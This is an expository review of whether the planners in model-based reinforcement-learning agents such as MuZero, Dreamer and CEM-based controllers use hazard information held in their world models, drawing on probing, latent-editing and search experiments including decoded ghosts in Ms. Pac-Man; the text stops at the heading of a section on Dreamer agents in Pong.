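# Do the planners of model-based agents use the safety-relevant state in their world models?

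## World models, planners and how to test whether one uses the other

A model-based agent is a computer program that learns how its surroundings respond to its actions and uses what it has learned, called its world model, to choose what to do next. These agents play board and video games and move robot arms, and researchers are testing them on cars. In 1943, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that living things survive by holding "working models" of the world in their minds. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces the present use of the term "world model" back to Craik.

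Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, write the definition as a probability:

$$p_\theta(s', o', r \mid s, a)$$

A world model here is a model with learned parameters $\theta$ that, given the present state $s$ and an action $a$, assigns probabilities to the next state $s'$, the next observation $o'$ and the reward $r$, a number that measures how well the agent is doing at its task. The world model only forecasts, and a separate part, the planner, uses the forecasts to choose actions. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls the world model descriptive and the planner normative, because the planner picks actions to optimise an objective. Engineers can replace either part without changing the other, and treating the two as one makes it hard to tell where a failure began.

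Harm often depends on one fact about a situation, such as where the drop is, what the other vehicle is doing or how much fuel remains. The world model may hold that fact while the planner chooses the same action it would have chosen without it. An investigator who sees only the accident cannot tell whether the world model lacked the fact or the planner didn't use it. The two failures need different repairs, because better sensing or prediction will not help an agent whose planner gives the danger no weight.

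### Latent states and rollouts

A camera image contains many thousands of numbers, most of them irrelevant to choosing an action. World models therefore usually compress the situation into a latent state, a much shorter list of numbers with no meanings assigned in advance. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) divides a typical world model into four learned functions. An encoder turns the current observation into a latent state. A recurrent update carries forward information from earlier observations and actions, so the state can still include an object that has left the camera's view. A dynamics model predicts the next latent state, and a decoder turns latent states back into images.

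The dynamics model produces a rollout when it runs on its own output, with an action supplied at each step. A rollout is a sequence of predicted states that have not been checked against sensor data. Oh uses "trajectory" only for sequences from the real environment.

The contents of a latent state depend on what the model is trained to predict. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version of Dreamer, a family of agents whose latent state is trained to predict the input image, the reward, and whether the episode will continue. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a game-playing agent whose state is trained to predict only rewards, the value of a position and the moves worth considering, an approach known as value equivalence.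 A wall on the screen will probably leave some trace in a Dreamer state even if it doesn't matter to the task, because the decoder has to reconstruct it. MuZero doesn't reconstruct the image, so nothing in its training favors keeping information about the wall unless that information improves its other predictions.

### Three ways of choosing an action

Murphy's overview of learning by reward, *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), divides planning by when it happens. Decision-time planning uses the world model each time the agent must act. Background planning uses it beforehand to train a policy, a network that maps states directly to actions.

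MuZero plans at decision time, by tree search. The root of the tree is the latent state of the present position. Each simulation starts there and works downwards, taking at every node the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c \, P(s,a) \, \frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average return that earlier simulations found for the action, and $P$ is the probability that the policy network gave it before any search. $N(s)$ is the number of choices that earlier simulations made at that node, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times they chose this action, and $c$ starts near 1.25 and grows slowly. At the edge of the tree, the simulation calls the dynamics function once, adds the predicted state as a new node, and updates the averages along the path it took. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games, then samples a move, giving more probability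 to those the simulations tried more often. A hazard can affect this decision through the predicted reward, the predicted value or the probability $P$. The effect through $P$ needs no lookahead and can be strong. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that a fully trained MuZero played Atari well even with a single simulation, when the policy network alone chose the moves.

Dreamer does its looking ahead during training. Starting from states in the agent's stored experience, the world model and a policy network (the actor) generate rollouts of up to 16 steps. Another network, the critic, estimates how much reward a state will lead to in the long run. Training makes the actor more likely to take actions whose imagined return beats the critic's estimate. The return is

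$$R_t = r_t + \gamma c_t \left( (1-\lambda) v_t + \lambda R_{t+1} \right)$$

where $r_t$ is the predicted reward, $v_t$ the critic's estimate, $\gamma$ a discount of 0.997 and $\lambda$ a weight that balances the critic against the rest of the rollout. The flag $c_t$ is 1 if the model predicts that the episode goes on and 0 if it predicts the end. A deadly hazard can therefore count in two ways, by lowering $r_t$ or by setting $c_t$ to zero, which wipes out all later reward.

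Hafner and colleagues write that the finished agent acts "by sampling from the actor network without lookahead planning". The actor still takes the latent state, the world model's summary of the present, as input at every step, but the model's forecasts no longer affect its actions. An engineer could therefore delete the reward predictor and the component that predicts the next latent state without the next observation, and the agent would behave as before.

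Model-predictive control also plans at decision time, without a tree. The agent looks for the whole sequence of actions that scores best under the model, executes only the beginning of it, observes what happened and plans again. The crudest search is random shooting, which tries random sequences and keeps the best. The cross-entropy method (CEM) concentrates its sampling where good sequences turned up. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, used it in PlaNet, the agent from which Dreamer grew:

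1. For each future time step up to a fixed horizon, start with a bell curve over possible actions, with mean zero and variance one.
2. Draw a batch of action sequences from these curves.
3. Roll each sequence out in the world model and add up the rewards that the model predicts.
4. Keep the best few sequences and refit the curves to them.
5. Repeat the sampling, scoring and refitting for a set number of rounds.
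6. Execute the mean action for the current step, take in the next observation, and start over with fresh curves.

PlaNet's decoder shapes the latent state during training but is not used during planning, when the search works only with latent states.

The planning objective, the number that ranks the sequences, need not be a reward. Researchers used *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a video model from Meta, to plan the movements of real robot arms. They scored each sequence by the distance between the predicted final state and the encoding of a photograph of the goal. This objective doesn't measure what happens along the way, so an obstacle changes the score only if it changes the predicted final state. Planners of this type have needed a lot of computation, but the amount is falling. The planner used with V-JEPA 2 drew 800 samples in each of 10 rounds and took 16 seconds per action. *Reinforced Planning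 with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a learned planner, RP1, that matches or beats the strongest existing planners in three domains with 9 rollouts per decision, compared with 9,000 for its strongest competitor.

A planner can also choose badly with a perfect model. Model-predictive control in this form commits to a sequence of moves without accounting for what the agent will see along the way. In Murphy's example, going down earns a certain 20, while going up leads at random to one of two places. Each place has one move that earns 30 and one that earns nothing, and the right move differs between them. A planner that has to fix both moves in advance values going up at 15, so it goes down. A planner that accounts for seeing which place it has reached before choosing the second move values going up at 30.

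"Using the model" therefore means different things for different agents. In MuZero and CEM, the predictions made when choosing an action must change how the agent compares its options. In Dreamer, predictions made during training must have shaped the actor, and the actor must respond to the current latent state. Scrambling the rollouts at decision time reveals a lot about a CEM agent but nothing about a Dreamer agent, because Dreamer makes no rollouts at that point.

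### Availability, authority and capacity to respond

Three terms adapted from *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of a driving model, distinguish the possible faults. Availability is whether a safety-relevant variable can be recovered from the latent state. Authority is how much the plan changes when only that variable changes. Capacity to respond, which the study calls "action-side sufficiency", is whether the planner can produce the safe action when it is given the danger directly, for instance as a constraint on the plan.

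Authority has the most exact definition. Let $h_1$ be a scene with the hazard and $h_0$ the same scene without it, let $e$ stand for everything else the agent receives, and let $q$ be the planner's probability distribution over plans. Then

$$\Delta_h(e) = D\big(q(h_1, e),\; q(h_0, e)\big)$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are. A value of zero means that the hazard makes no difference to the plan. How large a value is large enough has no general answer. Cercola and colleagues compare the hazard's effect with that of an input already known to matter, and they call authority insufficient when the effect is small by that comparison and the plan still makes contact with the obstacle.

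A robot arm can hit a glass for different reasons. If the arm's latent state contains no information about the glass, changing the objective will not make the arm avoid it. If the information is there but every movement open to the arm is too coarse to miss the glass, the arm lacks the capacity to respond, and a larger penalty for breakage will not help either. A collision points to the information's lack of authority over the arm's plan only when the information is available and a safe movement exists.

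### What each test can show

Probes test whether a variable is available in the latent state. A probe is a small model that an experimenter trains to predict the variable from the latent state while the agent stays fixed. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) fitted a separate linear regression for each physical quantity, such as a position or a velocity, training it on 80% of the episodes and testing it on the remaining 20%. Splitting by episode matters because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a probe tested on the neighbours of its training frames could succeed by memory. The paper also trained a control on shuffled targets, which had no true link to the state, and reported each probe's error as a percentage of the control's. A score of 100% means that the probe predicted the quantity no better than the control did.

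Even a probe that passes such checks does not show that the planner uses the variable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives two reasons. The probe may have detected something that is only correlated with the variable, and the later stages of the network may not use what the probe found. A third reason applies to world models such as PlaNet and Dreamer, which train their latent states to reproduce the image. A visible hazard is therefore likely to be decodable from those states even if no reward, value or action depends on it.

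*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) provides direct evidence that a probe can rely on features that have little effect on a network's behaviour. The paper split a network's activations into many separate features, altered groups of them, and compared the effects with those of altering random groups. Altering many of the features on which a probe relied heavily changed the probe's answer but had little effect on the network's behaviour. Altering a smaller set changed both. The probe's weights did not distinguish the two kinds of feature.

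Editing the latent state tests more directly whether the planner uses it. The experimenter changes the part of the state that encodes the hazard, runs the world model forward and checks whether the predictions change, then whether the plan does. These are separate results because a prediction can change without altering any choice. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) warns that an activation transplanted from another run can change an output for reasons unrelated to what the activation encodes. In that work, a cue in the prompt changed language models' decisions, and the researchers could locate and recover structure related to the cue, but in the main analysis none of the sensitivity measures survived its control. For world models, *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires that an edit start the intended sequence of predicted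 states, not just change an immediate readout, and that its effect be distinguishable from those of an empty edit, a random edit and an edit aimed at the wrong target.

Matched scenes can measure how much a hazard affects a model's plans without access to its internals. The experimenter presents the same situation with and without the hazard and compares the plans. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a test of driving models, inserts an object into the vehicle's path and reports a trajectory invariance rate, the percentage of cases in which the planned path shifts, on average, by less than a small set distance. A high rate means that the object usually has little effect on the plan. It doesn't identify the cause, because a model that never encoded the object would get the same rate as one that encoded it and gave it no weight. Distinguishing the two also requires a probe that tests whether the model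 encodes the object.

Testing a planner's capacity to respond requires changing its objective. If the agent avoids the hazard once the objective explicitly penalizes it, with the world model untouched, then the predictions were good enough, a safe plan was within reach, and the old objective was at fault. The objective is simple to replace in CEM, but MuZero and Dreamer also need their value estimates and policy retrained, because these were learned under the old objective. Published changes of objective do not always leave the world model untouched. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) replaces plain distance to the goal with a learned estimate of the cost of getting there, but it does so by training the encoder differently, which changes the latent state as well as the score.

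### Two routes and one hazard

Suppose an agent can reach its goal by a 4-step route that crosses a hazard or by a 6-step detour that avoids it. Each step lowers a route's score by 1, and the planner takes the route with the higher score.

| Penalty for the hazard in the score | Short route | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | −6 | Short route |
| 1 | −5 | −6 | Short route |
| 10 | −14 | −6 | Detour |

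With a penalty of 10, the agent goes round the hazard. With a penalty of 1, it walks into the hazard, although its planner subtracts a point for it. With no penalty, it also walks in, and its score for the short route is −4 whether or not the hazard is there. An observer who sees only the route cannot tell the last two agents apart, and a matched pair of scenes would give both an authority of zero over the action. The scores do distinguish them, because removing the hazard raises the short route from −5 to −4 in one agent and leaves it at −4 in the other. A test therefore has to measure scores as well as actions. The practical difference is large, since any penalty above 2 would make the agent that already counts the hazard go round it, whereas the other may first need a world model that predicts the hazard.

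Scores can also reveal a search failure, which the table leaves out. If the penalty is 10 and a planner that works by sampling never samples the detour, the best score it finds is −14 and the agent enters the hazard. Weighting the hazard more heavily would not change this. Testers can check for this failure by giving the planner the detour to score. If the detour scores −6, the search was at fault.

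*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of check on CEM planners that draw 300 samples in each of 30 rounds, or 9,000 per plan. The tasks involved no hazards, only goals such as pushing a T-shaped block into place or opening a door, and lower scores were better. CEM failed on 20 of 64 block-pushing tasks. In 17 of those failures, a known solution scored lower than all 900 recorded candidates, so the planner would have chosen that solution if it had sampled it. In Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the known solution never scored lower than CEM's own candidates, and the planner preferred plans that failed.

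To find out why, the researchers applied the same cost to the real outcomes and to the outcomes the world model had predicted. In Metaworld, the cost distinguished successes from failures with a score of 0.94 on real outcomes but only 0.54 on predicted ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The cost was sound, so the problem was the world model's predictions.

More searching does not fix this and can make it worse. If each predicted cost is the true cost plus a random error of typical size $\sigma$, the candidate with the lowest predicted cost among $N$ similar ones looks better than it is by about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, or roughly $4.3\sigma$ for 9,000 candidates. This figure is only a guide, because it assumes a fixed set of candidates with independent errors, and CEM keeps adapting its samples. Still, Jia and colleagues found the pattern it suggests: a search four times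 larger lowered the real cost only where search had been the problem. When a hazard is involved, a planner of this kind will therefore tend to select, from thousands of rollouts, those in which the model has wrongly left out the harm.

A Dreamer agent does not score a list of routes when it acts, so the closest substitutes to inspect are the actor's probability for each action and the critic's value for the current state, both measured with and without the hazard. A drop in the critic's value when the hazard appears is evidence that the hazard mattered in training, but the critic does not choose the action, so the actor may still move toward the hazard.

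## MuZero: blurred ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man and a search that stays close to habit

In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze, eating dots and avoiding ghosts. The player loses a life by touching a ghost, except for a short time after eating a power pill, when the ghosts can be eaten for points. The safety-relevant variables are each ghost's position and whether it is edible. MuZero plays by searching a tree of predictions from its world model, so both variables could influence its moves through the search. Researchers have tried to reconstruct images of the ghosts from MuZero's latent state, and others have measured how much the search improves its play. Their results suggest that the policy network, which proposes moves before any search, accounts for most of the agent's skill in this game, and that the world model is least accurate about moves the agent rarely makes.

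### Three networks and one loss

MuZero consists of three neural networks that learn together. In the notation of Schrittwieser and colleagues, they compute

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\ldots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

The representation network $h$ turns the observations so far into a latent state. The dynamics network $g$ predicts the reward and the next latent state from a latent state and a candidate action. The prediction network $f$ estimates which actions the search would favour ($p$) and how much reward will follow ($v$). The index $k$ counts imagined steps, so $s^3$ is the latent state three imagined steps ahead.

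Training takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes its beginning, and runs the dynamics network through the actions that the agent really took. The loss adds up three prediction errors at each imagined step:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{k=0}^{5} \left( E^k_{\text{reward}} + E^k_{\text{value}} + E^k_{\text{policy}} \right) + \text{penalty for large weights}$$

Each $E$ measures how far a prediction is from its target. The target for the reward is $u$, the reward that the agent received at that point of the recording. The target for the policy is the share of visits that each action got in the search. The target for the value, $z$, is the final result in board games. In Atari it is

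$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1} u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

which combines $n$ real rewards with the search's own estimate $\nu$ of everything that comes after them.

A ghost can influence training only by changing one of these targets. Ms. Pac-Man doesn't subtract points for a lost life, so the harm appears in the data as fewer points later. The loss doesn't compare a predicted latent state with the one that $h$ computes from the next real screen, so only these targets can train the dynamics network to keep track of the ghost.

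### Value equivalence and a pit missing from the data

The principle behind this loss is value equivalence, which Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, defined by means of the Bellman update. The update takes a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a number to every state:

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s') \,\big]$$

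The Bellman update gives the expected reward for one step under the policy, plus the discounted value of the next state. Two models are *value equivalent*, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions, if they give the same update for every pairing of policy and function. They may differ in any way that doesn't affect these updates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes the practical benefit that a small model can be good enough for a restricted set of policies even if it would generate observations poorly.

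That restriction is the weak point for safety. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) extended the idea from single updates to the long-run value of each policy in the set. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) point out in *What model does MuZero learn?* that guaranteeing optimal planning then requires equivalence for every deterministic policy. That includes policies that lead straight into a hazard, and an agent that has learned to avoid the hazard produces no data about them.

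Suppose an agent stands at a junction. Going left earns 1 point and ends the episode, while going right leads into a pit and loses 100 points. In every recorded episode the agent went left.

| | Going left | Going right |
|---|---|---|
| Real outcome | 1 | −100 |
| Prediction of model A | 1 | −100 |
| Prediction of model B | 1 | 0 |

Both models fit every recorded reward and return exactly. They are value equivalent for the policy of always going left, but their predictions for going right differ by 100 points. The policy targets cannot distinguish the models either, because those targets come from the agent's own search, which favors left under both models.

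Now suppose rubble blocks the left path, and both models correctly predict a reward of −5 for climbing over it. A planner with model A still goes left because −5 is better than −100, but a planner with model B goes right and falls into the pit.

If model B had predicted 2 points for going right, the search would have preferred that route, the agent would have fallen, and the next round of training would have included the fall. Learning from its own play therefore tends to correct MuZero when it overrates a hazard enough to try it, but only after an accident. An error can persist if it leaves the hazard looking slightly worse than the usual move.

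The example is idealised, because MuZero does explore. It samples its move from the visit counts $N$ according to

$$\pi(a) = \frac{N(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/T}}$$

and in Atari training the temperature $T$ falls from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25. If a search of 50 simulations gives one action 49 visits and another a single visit, the agent takes the rare action once in 50 times at the start of training. At the final temperature it does so about once in 5.8 million times. The store of Atari play from which the networks learn holds only the latest 125,000 sequences of 200 moves, so early accidents eventually leave the training data. Late in training, the real agent comes close to the one at the junction.

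Better coverage of the possible actions can remove the problem in simple systems. In *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved that a MuZero-style method, which learns its latent dynamics only by predicting costs, finds a near-optimal controller from a finite amount of data. Their proof relies on two assumptions that do not hold in a maze with a pit in one corner. The data must come from random control inputs, which push the system in every direction, and the dynamics must be linear, so that behaviour in one region determines behaviour everywhere else.

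Randomness in the model also causes a problem. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, showed that MuZero's loss suits a model that predicts one next state, as the original MuZero does, but gives the wrong training signal to a model that samples among several possible ones. For a sampling model, the loss contains an extra term equal to the variance of the predicted values.

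Suppose a ghost catches the player one time in ten, and that being caught is worth 0 and escaping is worth 10. A model that predicts both outcomes at their true rates has an average of 9 and a variance of 9, so its penalty is 9. A model that always predicts an intermediate state worth 9 has the right average and no penalty. Training would favour the second model, in which the player is never caught. Voelcker and colleagues remove this bias from model learning by estimating the variance and subtracting it.

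### Decoding the ghosts

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, looked for the contents of MuZero's latent states by turning them back into pictures. They trained one agent for each of five games: 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong. Each agent had an additional network, a decoder, that learned jointly with the rest by minimising

$$L = L_{\text{MuZero}} + \lambda_d L_d + \lambda_c L_c$$

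The decoder loss $L_d$ measures how much the decoded picture differs from the real one. The consistency loss $L_c$ measures how much a predicted latent state differs from the state that the representation network computes when the real screen arrives. The weights were $\lambda_d = 25$ and $\lambda_c = 1$ for the Atari games, and $\lambda_d = 1$ and $\lambda_c = 0$ for the board games.

In the board games, the decoder placed the stones accurately for positions from late in training. In the Atari games, it reproduced most outlines but had trouble with small moving objects, leaving out the ball in Breakout and blurring it in Pong. In Ms. Pac-Man, it could not draw any moving object clearly, even when the state was encoded directly from the real screen rather than predicted. The pictures got worse as the dynamics network ran further ahead, especially beyond the five steps used in training.

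| Game | Score with decoder | Score without decoder | Effect of much larger searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Go | 1088.74 | 1000.00 | Stronger play |
| Gomoku | 1048.96 | 1000.00 | Stronger play |
| Breakout | 358.90 | 383.17 | Weaker play at thousands of simulations |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4528.70 | 3732.80 | Weaker play at thousands of simulations |
| Pong | 19.65 | 20.07 | No change |

The board-game scores are Elo ratings, set so that the agent without a decoder scores 1000. Guei and colleagues conclude that the decoder had no significant effect on play overall. In Ms. Pac-Man the agent with the decoder scored 21% more, but each condition had only one agent, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

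Both Ms. Pac-Man agents were also weak. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) trained MuZero agents that scored a median of about 45,000 points in the same game, ten times as many as these agents. Guei and colleagues used small networks and only 18 simulations per move, so a stronger agent's latent states might yield clearer ghosts.

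The latent state may still represent the ghosts even though the decoded images blur them. In Breakout, the decoder left out the ball, yet the agent scored about 359 points, and it could hardly have kept returning the ball without some information about where it was. The networks that choose moves can apparently use information about the ball that the decoder does not show.

The decoder is trained on a loss averaged over the picture, so omitting a small object adds almost nothing to the loss. An object 5 pixels wide and 5 high covers 0.27% of a 96-by-96-pixel screen. Uncertainty also produces blur. If a latent state leaves two places equally likely for a ghost, the picture with the lowest expected squared error shows a half-strength ghost in each. A planner could still use such a state, since it rules out the rest of the maze.

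In Guei and colleagues' Breakout tests, the quality of the reconstructions depended heavily on the decoder weight, which sets how hard training pushes for good pictures, but had little relation to how well the agent played. With a decoder weight of 15 or less, most reconstructions were wrong. At 25 or more they were much better, and the consistency loss made them clearer still. Across all eight combinations of weights, however, the scores stayed between about 331 and 384 with no clear trend.

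Joint training also biases the test in the other direction. The decoder's errors change the weights of the representation and dynamics networks, which pushes the latent state to keep details of the screen that an ordinary MuZero might discard. A sharp picture of a wall would therefore show that this modified agent had kept the wall, but not that MuZero does so when trained on its own loss. A probe avoids this bias because it leaves the agent fixed. For Ms. Pac-Man, it would have to read each ghost's coordinates from the latent states of an agent trained without a decoder. Guei and colleagues did not run this test, so it remains unknown whether the ghosts' positions can be read from ordinary MuZero's latent states.

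### When averaging helps the search

Inaccurate predictions need not produce bad moves, because tree search averages many of them. Guei and colleagues write the estimate for an action as

$$\bar{X} = \mu + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i$$

where $\mu$ is the action's true value and $\delta_i$ is the error in the $i$-th of $n$ simulations. They tested the averaging by comparing the mean of up to 30 successive predicted values with the mean computed from the corresponding real states. In Go, averaging reduced the error substantially, probably because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. Gomoku followed a similar pattern, with errors levelling off at around 0.2. In Pong averaging made no difference, because the errors leaned consistently in one direction, though they stayed within bounds.

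Guei and colleagues chose these three games because their dynamics networks were comparatively good, and they did not repeat the measurement in Ms. Pac-Man or Breakout. Averaging would not correct the error caused by a missing ghost. Suppose a move leads to positions that are all worth 5. Estimates of 2, 8, 3 and 7 average to the right answer. But if the world model has lost a ghost and every estimate is 4 too high, the average is 9 no matter how many simulations the search runs.

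The search can also run past the end of a game, because MuZero gives final states no special treatment inside the tree. In a Gomoku search that Guei and colleagues decoded, White completed a row of five after Black had already won. The predicted value still favoured Black, and across 500 games the values predicted past the end stayed accurate for about ten steps. This is encouraging for hazards that end an episode, since the search has to keep treating the outcome as bad without adding rewards from steps that could never happen. Nobody has measured whether it does this after Ms. Pac-Man loses her last life.

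Larger searches improved play in Go and Gomoku, but performance in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man declined once searches reached thousands of simulations. Guei and colleagues suggest that accumulated value errors were responsible. Hamrick and colleagues provide better evidence for this from Minipacman, a simplified game with partly random ghosts. They tested trained agents on unfamiliar mazes, using either the learned model or a perfect simulator of the game for search. Scores fell sharply beyond 125 simulations with the learned model, but began to decline only at 3,125 with the simulator. Much of the early decline therefore came from the learned dynamics, and the later decline came from the value and policy networks, the only learned parts still in use with the simulator. The size of the effect varies between agents, since Schrittwieser and colleagues found only a slight loss when they extended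 the searches of their much stronger Atari agents.

### Predictions for actions the agent rarely takes

He and colleagues tested directly whether MuZero's model is value equivalent. They trained 30 agents in Cart Pole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, 30 in a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 in Breakout. For a sequence of $h$ actions, they measured the error

$$\left|\, \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} \;-\; \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k u_t^k \,\right|$$

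where, in their notation, $r$ is the true reward and $u$ is the reward that the model predicts. For the agent's own behaviour the error was close to zero over short stretches and grew with their length. The model was thus not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced its training data.

The researchers also evaluated every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four actions in the other two tasks, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. The model's error was larger for less likely sequences, in all three tasks and throughout training. They also compared models and policies saved at different stages of training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the policies that the same agents learned later, so a deeper search in an early model would not have found those better policies.

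To test how this affects planning, He and colleagues gave the search more freedom. They replaced the policy prior $P(s,a)$, the action probabilities that the policy network supplies before the search, with equal probabilities for all actions. They also replaced the value network with random rollouts inside the model, so that the result depended only on the model. This free search worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much worse than it did with the true dynamics, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

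Restoring the prior helped. Given enough simulations, search with the learned model then did better than the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but still not in Breakout. In Cart Pole, the model's predictions were more accurate on the paths followed by searches guided by the prior than on the paths of a free search, which may explain why the prior matters. He and colleagues conclude that the prior not only speeds up the search but also keeps it near actions that the model predicts well.

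The value network has the same weakness. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action without using the prior, and performance collapsed. This happened even with a perfect simulator, when the value network was the only learned component the search relied on. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, picking whichever of the five available moves had the highest estimated value was far worse than following the policy network, probably because the value network was most often wrong about positions reached by moves the agent would not normally make.

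None of these experiments labelled any action as dangerous, so any conclusion about hazards is an inference. A trained policy avoids actions that lowered its reward in the past, so dangerous actions are likely to be among the rare ones. If so, MuZero's predictions may be worst for the actions that matter most for safety. However, most unlikely sequences are probably clumsy or pointless rather than dangerous, and the networks may retain some of what they learned from accidents early in training. Measurement is also complicated because a crash in Lunar Lander changes the score far more than a slow descent does, which leaves room for larger errors. Researchers could test the inference by taking equally unlikely sequences from these experiments and comparing the model's errors on those that end in a crash with its errors on those that don't.

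### How the prior can keep the search from an escape

The prior protects MuZero from its model's worst predictions by steering the search away from unfamiliar moves, sometimes strongly, whether those moves lead into danger or out of it. When selecting actions during the search, MuZero rescales each action's average return $Q$ to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the current tree. It then adds a bonus of $c\,P(s,a)\sqrt{N(s)}/(1+N(s,a))$, which grows with the prior probability $P$.

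Suppose only two moves are available, and the prior gives the usual one a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01. A new hazard now lies on the usual path. The model predicts it correctly, so the usual move has a rescaled return of 0, the lowest possible. The untried move also starts at 0. If the search begins with the usual move and has simulated it $n$ times, the formula compares

$$0.99\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n} \qquad \text{with} \qquad 0.01\,\sqrt{n}$$

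because $c$ is the same for both. The other move gets its first simulation only when $1+n$ is greater than 99. In Atari, MuZero would therefore spend all 50 of its simulations on the usual move and then make that move. The world model would have predicted the danger, and the prediction would have had no authority over the action.

This can happen only if the prior doesn't change in response to the hazard. The policy network takes the same latent state as input as the value network, and it has usually learned to propose a different move for ghosts like those in its training data. During training, MuZero also adds random noise to the prior at the root, which makes this outcome less likely. The risk is greatest when a hazard changes the predicted reward or value but is too unfamiliar to change the policy network's proposal. Running more simulations would help in that case, although larger searches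 also go further into the region where the model is unreliable.

### How much search adds when the agent acts

Hamrick and colleagues measured how much MuZero's performance depends on searching at test time. They trained agents with search, then had them act from the policy prior alone. On a scale where 0 is an untrained agent and 100 is the full MuZero, these agents had a median score of 90.3 over eight tasks. They scored 92.5 in Ms. Pac-Man, 96.8 in Minipacman and 100.3 in the mine-rescue game Hero. Search was crucial in only two tasks. Without it, agents scored 55.5 in 9×9 Go and 32.6 in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum.

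Search contributed much more during training. In Ms. Pac-Man, agents that used full search only to compute training targets reached 46.0, and agents that used it only to choose their training moves reached 57.7. Using it for both gave the 92.5. Much of what MuZero gains from its world model in this game therefore ends up in the policy network, as it does in Dreamer. These results didn't depend on the lack of a decoder. When Hamrick and colleagues also trained agents on five of the tasks to reconstruct their observations, the agents usually started improving sooner, but their final performance changed little.

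He and colleagues seem to contradict this, because the full MuZero clearly outperformed its policy prior throughout training in all three of their tasks. Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement, and so may the state of the policy network. He and colleagues suggest that search could add little in the earlier experiments because the policy was already nearly optimal. The advantage they found came from the search as a whole, including its value network, and it disappeared in Breakout when they replaced that network with rollouts. Their result shows that search can improve on habit, but not that the dynamics network's predictions were responsible.

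An average score is also a poor guide to rare dangers. An agent that reaches 92.5 without search could be losing the remaining points evenly across the game, or it could be losing them in a few positions where a ghost blocks the usual route and only search would find a way out. Hamrick and colleagues' scores don't distinguish these possibilities. To tell them apart, experimenters would have to collect positions in which the policy network's top-ranked move leads to a ghost, and compare the moves the agent chooses with and without search.

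One result in Ms. Pac-Man does suggest that the search can respond to better information. Hamrick and colleagues gave their agents only the last four frames, from which it is impossible to predict when the ghosts will turn from edible to dangerous, so no latent state computed from those frames can contain that timing. When the researchers kept the same search procedure but replaced the learned model with the game's simulator, which does contain the timing, the score more than doubled at 625 simulations. They warn that this information may exaggerate what a realistic model could achieve. The simulator also corrected every other error in the dynamics, so the ghosts' timing may account for only part of the improvement.

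### Editing the latent state

The missing evidence is an experiment that edits MuZero's latent state and measures the effect on its search. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* comes closest for the world model. It describes changing a latent state of 192 numbers once, running the model for 12 more steps, and comparing the rollout with a simulator's version of the altered situation. The experiment measures predictions and has no planner. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) transplanted activations inside chess-playing networks to study how they process future moves, but those networks are not MuZero. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) intervened on a Sokoban agent that has no explicit world model.

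An edited ghost could change MuZero's move through habit, meaning the policy network's prior, or through lookahead, so an experiment would need to separate the two. After finding a direction in the latent state that encodes a ghost's position, researchers could move the ghost and run the search twice, once with a new prior computed from the edited state and once with the original prior kept at the root. If the move changed only with the new prior, the ghost would be affecting it through habit. If the move changed in both runs, the predictions further down the tree would be enough to change it without the new prior. The researchers would also have to record the predicted returns, since a strong prior can keep the visit counts the same even when the edit changes those returns.

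## Dreamer-style agents in Pong: strong players with unreliable world models

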